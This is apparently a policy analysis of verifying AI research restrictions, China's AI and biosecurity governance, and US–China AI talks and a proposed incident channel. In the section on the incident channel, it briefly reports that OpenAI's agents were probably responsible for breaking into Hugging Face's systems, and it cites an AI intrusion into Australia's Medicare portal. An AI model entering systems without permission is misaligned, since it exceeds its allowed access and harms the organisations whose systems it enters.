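Research needs far less equipment than training a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, which found that about half of those improvements needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. That is half the number the draft treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

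But ideas that look promising in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to notice. The people with the necessary skills also probably number only in the tens of thousands. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative.

His list has 28 measures, five of which are preventive steps rather than verification in the usual sense. The simplest measures could start quickly because governments already use them elsewhere. The US financial regulator, for instance, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. Software could read a company's code and alert inspectors only when it found forbidden work, which would protect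 trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that the software could not be fooled.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make it worse. A hidden project now needs skilled people as well as chips, and those people may talk. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only the chips. Scher is unsure how well governments could verify a ban on research, and he warns that they could use verification tools for political repression. His doubts about enforcing the draft treaty carry some weight because he is also one of its lead authors.

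### Released models and laboratory work

Chip monitoring targets the training of very large models. It does little about models that people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. It does even less about laboratory work.

| What a treaty might control | What inspectors could examine | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, electricity use, training records | Secret data centres |
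| Research | Staff, code, records of experiments | Small private projects |
| Released models | The published weights | How people use their copies |
| Biological misuse | DNA orders, laboratories, requests to closed models | Requests to downloaded models |

Open-weight models are in one respect the easiest of these to check. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it did not need to visit Z.ai or rely on the company's account. Any government with enough computers and expertise could likewise check whether published models met an agreed standard, but it would discover a breach only after copies had spread. Preventing dangerous releases would require tests before publication, and the developer would have to give someone access to the weights. A Chinese company might not trust an American institute with its weights, and an American company might not trust a Chinese one, so the two countries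 might have to run the same tests separately and exchange results. Neither could be certain that the other had reported honestly until the model was released.

Limits on training are also a poor fit for specialised biological models, which may need much less computing power than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for general models. By contrast, the draft treaty makes exceptions for safe models with a narrow purpose, so that medicine and other fields can keep benefiting. Someone would have to judge which biological models were safe, and counting chips would not help them do so.

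Even if every country obeyed the draft treaty from tomorrow, people would still have their copies of Kimi K3, and some DNA suppliers would still not screen orders. If Righetti's estimates are roughly right, the treaty would be valuable because it would prevent the development of more capable models that might help many more people through laboratory work. But a government worried mainly about pandemics could get some protection much more cheaply from an international body that placed dummy orders with DNA suppliers and published the results.

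## Chinese capabilities, laws and conduct

An international body could place dummy orders with Chinese DNA suppliers without Beijing's permission, but it couldn't make those suppliers start screening. The first half of claim 5, that strong governance needs China, depends on how much an arrangement without China would leave uncovered and whether China would comply with one that included it.

### What an arrangement without China would miss

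The gap would be largest for open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook downloads of American ones in 2025. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest model family on Hugging Face according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). In July, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* credited Chinese laboratories with "practically all" of the world's up-to-date open language models. By the autumn, American releases such as Muse Glimmer and Beam had made that an overstatement, but eight of the 13 open models in Reflection's tests were still Chinese.

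American safety policy barely reaches Chinese open-weight models. The White House has a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), policy consultant Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Some American officials would prefer to ban Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI and Google, urged the administration not to restrict the models. A ban would mainly affect businesses that obey the law, since an attacker could still download the weights.

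The gap in DNA synthesis is harder to measure because few public figures show each country's share of the market. GenScript belongs to the international consortium of firms that screen orders, so part of the Chinese industry already follows the consortium's common procedure. But Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in 2024 that the largest and most sophisticated gene synthesis company outside the consortium was also Chinese (Axios' *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say*). Foreign governments could refuse imports from that company, but they could not stop someone in China from ordering from it, and a disease released there could spread to every other country.

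China has a few of the world's 50 or so maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, though a national plan for 2016 to 2025 aimed for five to seven. Each country's laboratories add to the total risk of accidents, so a laboratory safety agreement without China would still cover most of these sites. It would miss a larger but unknown amount of work in China at lower containment levels, where scientists also study viruses that can spread between people.

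China plays only a small part in the bodies that might set common rules. GenScript belongs to the consortium, and Tianjin University worked with Johns Hopkins University and a global network of science academies on a voluntary code of conduct for biologists, published in 2021. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recounts that the United States did not invite China to the first meeting of the network of government AI testing institutes, which it held in San Francisco. China has since formed its own AI Safety and Development Association, which includes Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and could serve as a counterpart.

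### Stated concerns and legal duties

Chinese officials and their advisers now write about most of the dangers that worry Western researchers, but their texts differ greatly in what they require anyone to do.

| Text | Dangers it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law (2021) | Epidemics, laboratory accidents, misuse of biotechnology | Registration of listed purchases; no general duty to screen DNA orders |
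| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Weapons knowledge, loss of control, misuse of open models | Nothing |
| Chatbot rules (November 2025) | Mainly political content; also violence and discrimination | Checks on training data; refusal tests before launch |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai (July 2026) | Malicious use, loss of control | Nothing |
| Draft export controls on AI (October 2026) | Attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems | Registration of exports now; licences if the draft becomes law |

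The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to the concerns behind claim 1. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, published it with help from universities and companies. The framework warns that "extremist groups and terrorists" may use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on them out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision and be able to shut a system down in an emergency.

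They are vaguer about open models. They recognise that published weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions, but their only proposed remedy is better assessment of how flaws pass from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this unsatisfying.

Sheehan and Singer think Beijing wrote the framework mainly for a Chinese audience, rather than to impress foreigners. The regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. Within four months of the first version, officials had also drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards are now in force, but the ones Sheehan and Singer mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, which does nothing to prevent a biological attack.

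The binding rules show how the Chinese state regulates AI when a subject matters to it. According to 24.KG, a Kyrgyz news site relaying a Wall Street Journal report, companies have had to check their training data since November 2025 and show that at least 96% of it is safe. Before launch, a chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions likely to produce unwanted answers. Unsafe material includes violence, discrimination and calls to subvert the state. Sheehan and Singer say the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control political content.

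Regulators could also use this method for subjects other than politics. If they applied the 95% threshold to the high-risk biological requests in Reflection's test, all eight Chinese models and every American one would fail. Such a rule would improve the chatbots that companies run for the public, but users could still remove the refusals from models they download.

China's biosecurity law grew out of the SARS outbreak of 2003. Chinese policy still gives more attention to natural epidemics and laboratory safety than to deliberate attacks, which officials tend to regard as unlikely. This helps explain why the law does not require DNA suppliers to screen all their orders.

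### Whether Beijing will restrict open models

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports thresholds that include 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Biden's executive order used the same number of calculations as its threshold for reporting general-purpose models. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering immediately, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented for a draft of this kind.

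The draft may restrict open models less than its thresholds suggest. Kimi K3 is large enough to qualify, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), but the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some open-source exports. A top-ten rule is also based on a model's rank rather than its danger, so it would miss a model that ranks twentieth in 2028 even if that model could give an attacker more help than the best model of 2026.

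Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. Cheung and Wang cite Huang Li, who would bar developers from publishing any model weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. At a meeting held by China's highest court in May 2026, Chen Bing proposed that developers register basic models, undergo security reviews for frontier models and, in principle, keep the most sensitive ones closed. Neither proposal has become law yet. In July, heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors that the government was not pressing them to close their models (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026)).

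Beijing has reasons to wait, because open models bring Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad and let Chinese ministries and banks run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. That may be true of threats to the Chinese state, but researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used an open DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

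Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, offers another explanation: Chinese officials may expect American companies, whose models are about six months ahead, to run into any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This plan is sensible for dangers that appear quickly, as hacking ability often does, but much riskier for biology. The Active Site trial took its organisers more than a year, so an equally capable Chinese model could be free to download before anyone had measured how much the American one helped novices.

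Webster thinks a demonstration that AI can help create a dangerous pathogen might persuade Beijing to act. Even then, he expects officials might settle for filtering training data and making models better at refusing dangerous requests. China's leaders also have a selfish reason for caution, because a catastrophe traced to a Chinese model could bring the kind of blame they faced over COVID-19.

### What Chinese developers do about biological risk

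The most substantial Chinese work on this risk comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that the lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of severe risk in July 2025 and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. The lab's warning applied to both Chinese and foreign models. However, it tested only the models and ran no trials with people, and Chinese developers have yet to fill the gap in such trials that the Future of Life Institute's survey found in 2025.

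Chinese companies have recently taken more care over the hacking risks of their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. None of these precautions concerns biology, although Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' biological ability would "soon" reach a harmful level.

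Z.ai acted before the draft export controls appeared, but Tencent's change came only a few weeks after them, which suggests that Beijing may be able to alter companies' behaviour before a rule becomes law. Commercial motives may also have contributed. Alibaba earns more when customers run its best model on its cloud computing service. It had already withheld the weights of an earlier Qwen model, and Webster believes it did so for business reasons.

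### Xi's speech and the organisation in Shanghai

Xi has rarely spoken at length about AI in public. In July 2026 he addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai and devoted one of his four points to safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and urged countries to refine their measures against loss of control (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

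Xi did not mention biological weapons or pandemics in his conference speech, and he encouraged open-source development without saying how to reconcile it with control. The conference chair's statement went a little further, Xiao notes, by calling for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists and extremists. Xi's speech matters more than an ordinary conference address because Chinese officials often treat a leader's speech as a guide to future rules. Another DigiChina contributor, Kendra Schaefer, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

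The day before the speech, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Eight more soon joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Any state may join, but the United States and the European Union have stayed out.

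WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its three priorities are helping members build AI skills, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists safe development among WAICO's aims but describes no inspections or penalties. For now, the organisation belongs at the first degree of governance, exchange of information, combined with a good deal of development aid.

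Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the development bank that China founded a decade earlier, except that WAICO's main benefit to members is access to Chinese models. This gives Beijing a reason to keep publishing capable models. Members that rely on them might also accept Chinese safety standards, which could one day help with safety. Beijing would decide whether those standards cover biological misuse.

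### Doubts about China's word

The most serious allegation comes from the US State Department, whose yearly arms control reports say China had an offensive biological weapons programme before it joined the BWC in 1984. The department says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the programme, and it has raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. China denies ever having had such a programme and says it has always complied with the treaty.

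This is a weaker charge than the one against North Korea, which the department says has an active programme. "We can't determine" reflects the limits of what American officials know, and neither government can settle the matter without inspections. China has publicly supported talks on binding verification, though it risks little by doing so while Washington opposes them. Leaving China out of an agreement would not make any secret programme less dangerous, and it would give inspectors no access to one.

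The early weeks of COVID-19 count more heavily against China, because the delay is well documented. Other countries waited about nine days for a genome that Chinese laboratories had already decoded. The day after a team in Shanghai published it, the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification". Chinese officials maintain that they informed WHO promptly and shared the genome openly. Local officials who feared their superiors were probably responsible for some of the concealment, so a sincere promise from Beijing would not have been enough to prevent it. An agreement that depended on China to report its own failures would be vulnerable to the same kind of concealment.

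Drexel also points to a laboratory leak in 2019 that infected almost 12,000 people in China. The disease seems to have been brucellosis, caused by bacteria that escaped from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, although Axios reports it as chickenpox. The leak is evidence of poor safety at a large plant, but it was very unlikely to cause a pandemic because brucellosis rarely spreads from person to person.

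The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. Chinese officials want AI to be "secure and controllable", and Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. Arcesati explains that "controllable" can refer to political control, protection from hackers or a preference for Chinese technology. An American negotiator could therefore believe that both sides had agreed to prevent loss of control, while the Chinese side thought it had defended censorship or its chip industry.

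Webster replies that the meanings overlap, since a rogue AI system would also be a disaster for the Chinese Communist Party. A measure can reduce shared risk whatever its motive. If Beijing kept the weights of its most capable models inside China purely to protect Chinese technology, a terrorist abroad still couldn't download them. The ambiguity is a bigger problem in a treaty, where both sides must agree on what counts as a breach. Negotiators could avoid much of it by naming the act they want to prevent, such as publishing a model that fails an agreed biological test.

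There is also some evidence of China changing its rules after a scandal. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, the government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and created a national ethics committee. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* says that many of China's rules in this field now match Western ones, "at least on paper".

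China's record seems to depend on who broke the rules. Beijing acted against the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui and against the factories that made banned CFC-11. These were private offenders it had little reason to protect, and outsiders already knew what they had done. Beijing was much less open about COVID-19, when the facts embarrassed officials. Requiring Chinese DNA suppliers to screen orders would resemble the first two cases, especially if foreigners could test compliance with dummy orders, but requiring the Chinese military to disclose its research would not.

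Chinese analysts also distrust the United States. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that they expect Congress or a later president to undo American promises. They can point to the recent American withdrawal from the WHO. Some also fear that joint tests of AI models would be a cover for espionage. They would probably consider any inspection of a model's weights and code unacceptable, so binding rules with deep inspection of Chinese AI laboratories look unlikely for now.

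### Starting with allies or negotiating from a lead

Democracies could instead agree on rules among themselves and invite China later. They trust one another more and could move sooner. If they bought synthetic DNA only from firms that screen orders, they might also draw in Chinese firms that depend on exports. For example, a firm that earned 30% of its revenue from these countries would have a strong incentive to screen if doing so cost 2% of its revenue. A firm that sold almost entirely within China would have no such incentive, and the coalition would have no other way to reach its customers.

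A coalition has much less influence over open-weight models, which can spread without buyers. Even if it kept its own dangerous models closed, a Chinese laboratory could publish an equivalent. Chinese restrictions would likewise achieve little if an American company published the weights. Geopolitechs describes this as a reason for Washington to bring China in. It also gives a commercial reason, which is that if the United States reviews its most capable models before release and China doesn't, the delay helps Chinese companies catch up.

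The other alternative is to gain a lead over China first, then negotiate from strength. Dario Amodei argued for a version of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which democracies would use their advantage in chips and AI to gain a decisive lead, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These positions are compatible, since a country can restrict a rival's access to chips while discussing biological misuse with it.

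The bargaining power America gets from its AI lead depends on how long the lead is. Amodei told CNBC in 2026 that China might be only six to twelve months behind Anthropic's Mythos. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told his investors that he estimated the gap at two years, because he thought China had only 5% of America's computing power. Even two years is short compared with the Biological Weapons Convention talks, which began in 2022 and still haven't produced an inspection system. But American companies can maintain the lead by improving their models, so negotiators would not necessarily face a deadline.

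Negotiating from a lead may also make an agreement harder to reach. Some Chinese observers believe that the United States seeks common rules when its advantage is small and turns to pressure when that advantage is large. They would see an offer from a dominant United States as an attempt to keep China behind. A lead might still persuade China to accept limits on military AI that it would otherwise refuse, but it gives the United States no comparable leverage over a terrorist who downloads a six-month-old Chinese model that is already capable enough to help with an attack.

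### The invitation to Bletchley Park

In 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first AI summit. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration, which named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. The declaration imposed no duties, so China's signature is little evidence of whether it would keep a promise that restricted it. Britain and the United States still set up their AI safety institutes, although critics had feared that Beijing would use the summit to weaken Western plans.

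Britain included China in the broad meeting on shared dangers but kept it out of the coalition for sensitive work. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release. This protected American companies' secrets from Beijing, but it also left the new institutes without early access to Chinese models. Three years later, when AISI and CAISI wanted to examine models such as Kimi K3, Chinese developers had no obligation to give them access before publishing the weights.

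## The record of official US–China talks on AI

The second half of claim 5 is that the way to begin is with early talks between Washington and Beijing. The two governments have held official talks on AI only twice, in May 2024 and September 2026. They have a much longer record on cyberattacks and military accidents, where officials also had to handle sudden incidents while distrusting one another.

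### Earlier pledges and crisis lines

In September 2015, Xi Jinping visited President Barack Obama in Washington, and both promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Before the visit, the Obama administration had threatened sanctions, and Xi had sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to settle the terms. The two sides also agreed to hold ministerial meetings on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline.

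The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't explain all of it. By the end of 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. It banned only theft intended to help companies compete, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

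Crisis lines between the two countries have no better record. The two militaries have discussed safety at sea under a standing agreement since 1998, according to the Vietnamese news site VietnamPlus (*Mỹ, Trung Quốc họp tham vấn về an ninh quân sự*, 2026). In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In the first hours after the collision, American officials had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to take their calls.

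The two countries' defence ministries opened a direct telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use it to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese military did not connect the call, and Beijing said afterwards that Washington had not created the right atmosphere to talk. The equipment worked, but the Chinese side seems to have treated poor relations as a reason to refuse a conversation that the Americans wanted because relations were poor. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

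China has also stopped talks over disputes unrelated to their subject. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and drug trafficking. Climate talks resumed that November, but the two presidents did not agree to restart the military talks until November 2023. China suspended cooperation on climate change and drug trafficking even though both harm it too, so an AI dialogue limited to shared dangers would be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan.

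### Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at the same November 2023 meeting to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from several ministries.

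The Americans sent specialists in technology, while the lead Chinese negotiator was a specialist on the United States. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

Six months later, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi committed to human control of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement. That probably gives the meeting too much credit, because senior officials were also discussing nuclear weapons and AI elsewhere, but it may have helped.

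Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the summit, so neither can easily deny having made it. However, they gave up little by making it, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither can check whether the other is complying. The commitment also doesn't address terrorists' use of chatbots.

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments held no formal talks on AI for 28 months. That is more than twice the highest estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. When officials met again, people could download models better than any that had existed during the Geneva meeting.

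### How the talks restarted in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue between their governments when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent listed planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three main achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which would include terrorists. The Chinese announcement did not say what the talks would cover. Before the visit, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, had suggested that the countries "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China.

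Bessent expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took 18. On 20 September, he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most wanted to reopen.

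China did not respond publicly to the proposal at first. The report of the meeting by its official news agency, Xinhua, mentioned AI in a single sentence (carried by the state-run newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York*). Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their existing arrangement for trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The dialogue has therefore taken place at least once, although American officials said a few days later that the summit had created it.

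He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue, so the two sides are much closer in rank than they were in Geneva. A vice-premier can also give orders to several ministries, which a foreign ministry department head cannot. But both men spend most of their time on the economy, and the reports of the September session name no scientist, AI specialist or health official on either side.

The September AI session was part of the eighth round of US–China trade talks. Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks helps because officials on both sides know each other and have reasons to keep meeting. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too.

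### What the two governments announced

Xi arrived in Washington a few days after the New York session. Before the summit, Trump said AI would be a big topic but he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi called for development "always under human control". Both governments then published accounts of the outcome. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry.

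| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
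| Biological risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two texts match closely on substance, so they are better evidence of a real agreement than one side's claim would be. They differ over the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected the Americans' wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. This difference is minor, but it shows that one government may announce an agreement that the other describes as mere politeness.

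Trump also played down the subject. Al Bayan quotes him as telling reporters that he and Xi had not spent much time on it, and that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. If he believes China's interest in safety is an attempt to slow America down, he is unlikely to offer much in return for Chinese restraint.

Neither text reports that biological risk is on the agenda. The Straits Times article, by the news agency AFP, lists bioweapons among the dangers the countries share, but the list is AFP's own. Before the September session, the American side planned to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors could cover biology. Even so, biological risk has no confirmed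 place in the talks, although it provides the strongest case for shared rules and the United States and China are the two countries that would matter most to those rules.

### Before and after the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next stage to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he warned that their interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times).

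Exchanging test methods would go further than a hotline, because it could help each country find dangers in its own models. At the same dinner, Xie called for cooperation in trade, science and technology and for careful management of disagreements, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The article mentions no Chinese commitment to share test methods.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. American controls already restricted direct sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

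The presidents met for an hour on 19 November anyway. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting did not address the chip restrictions. This suggests that the talks can continue despite at least some disputes over technology, perhaps because the two sides had agreed not to discuss chips in them. But excluding chips also limits what the talks can achieve. For example, officials could not seriously discuss the cap on AI training that Scher and colleagues propose while chips were off the agenda.

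The evidence on what the presidents agreed about AI in Shenzhen is mixed. In a CNBC interview the next day, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then AI acting by itself in "major military actions", and finally the launch of any "major military operation". The first version would cover far more than the last, because stopping one missile is a military decision but not a major operation.

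The Chinese account is more general. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, whose account closely follows the Chinese one, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on AI, farm products and energy. It does not mention a military agreement either.

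The public record doesn't show whether China made the promise in private or Bessent read a military commitment into Xi's general phrase about human control. In 2024, both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons, so the lack of a Chinese text this time is a reason to treat Bessent's claim as unconfirmed. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". A soldier who spends a few seconds approving each target an AI system suggests is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

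The Shenzhen meeting may not have been a session of the AI dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that the two governments set the second session for 27 November, which would just meet their announced deadline. Bessent said on 10 November that preparations were under way.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports only trade items for that meeting: settling tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and deciding what happens to the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. No official has announced an AI agreement for Miami. If the truce failed, the AI dialogue would lose some of the goodwill that created it, and He and Bessent would have to deal with a trade dispute first.

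### Whether the incident channel works

Two months after the summit, the incident channel had not been set up. The Straits Times' report from Shenzhen describes an agreement in principle to "explore" an arrangement for sharing information about serious incidents. That is weaker than both governments' September promise to establish a channel. The arrangement's scope and operation remain unclear, and neither government has said which officials would send and receive the warnings.

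Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that for the channel to work, each country would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. They would probably also need to assign technical staff to the job.

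Companies have to report quickly because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. According to OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, the break-in took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had entered a Chinese company's computers instead and Beijing had called before 20 July, American officials could have said only that they had not ordered an attack and did not know who had. That might still have been worth saying, but Beijing would have had to take their word for it.

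Experts disagree about how serious an AI incident must be to warrant a warning. Triolo would expect a warning when an AI agent gets into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the countries to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many warnings that officials stop paying attention, but with a high one, officials might first use the channel during a crisis. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not said what information a warning would contain.

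The channel is poorly suited to biological risks, whatever the threshold. An AI company can see that its agents have broken into a website, but nobody monitors what a person asks a downloaded model. An outbreak would first appear as a cluster of sick patients, with no sign that AI was involved, and governments must already report such outbreaks to WHO. An AI channel could add to this only before an outbreak, for instance if one government found that a new model gave unusually dangerous help and warned the other before the weights became public.

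### The US–Soviet hotline and the naval agreement

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the proposed AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original was a teleprinter, which sends typed text. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Washington took about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the US and Soviet governments agreed to build a direct line, which opened that August. Operators tested it every hour.

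US and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a serious crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI channel would have to do something similar if one country's AI agent damaged a system in another and the first country's government wanted to explain that nobody had ordered it.

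But the hotline didn't limit any weapons. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 40,000 in 1986. Limits came from separate treaties, which took years to negotiate and relied on satellites, and later also inspectors, to check compliance. A communication channel needs much less trust than arms control, because a country gives up nothing by sending a message. For the same reason, it does little about dangerous capabilities that are already spreading.

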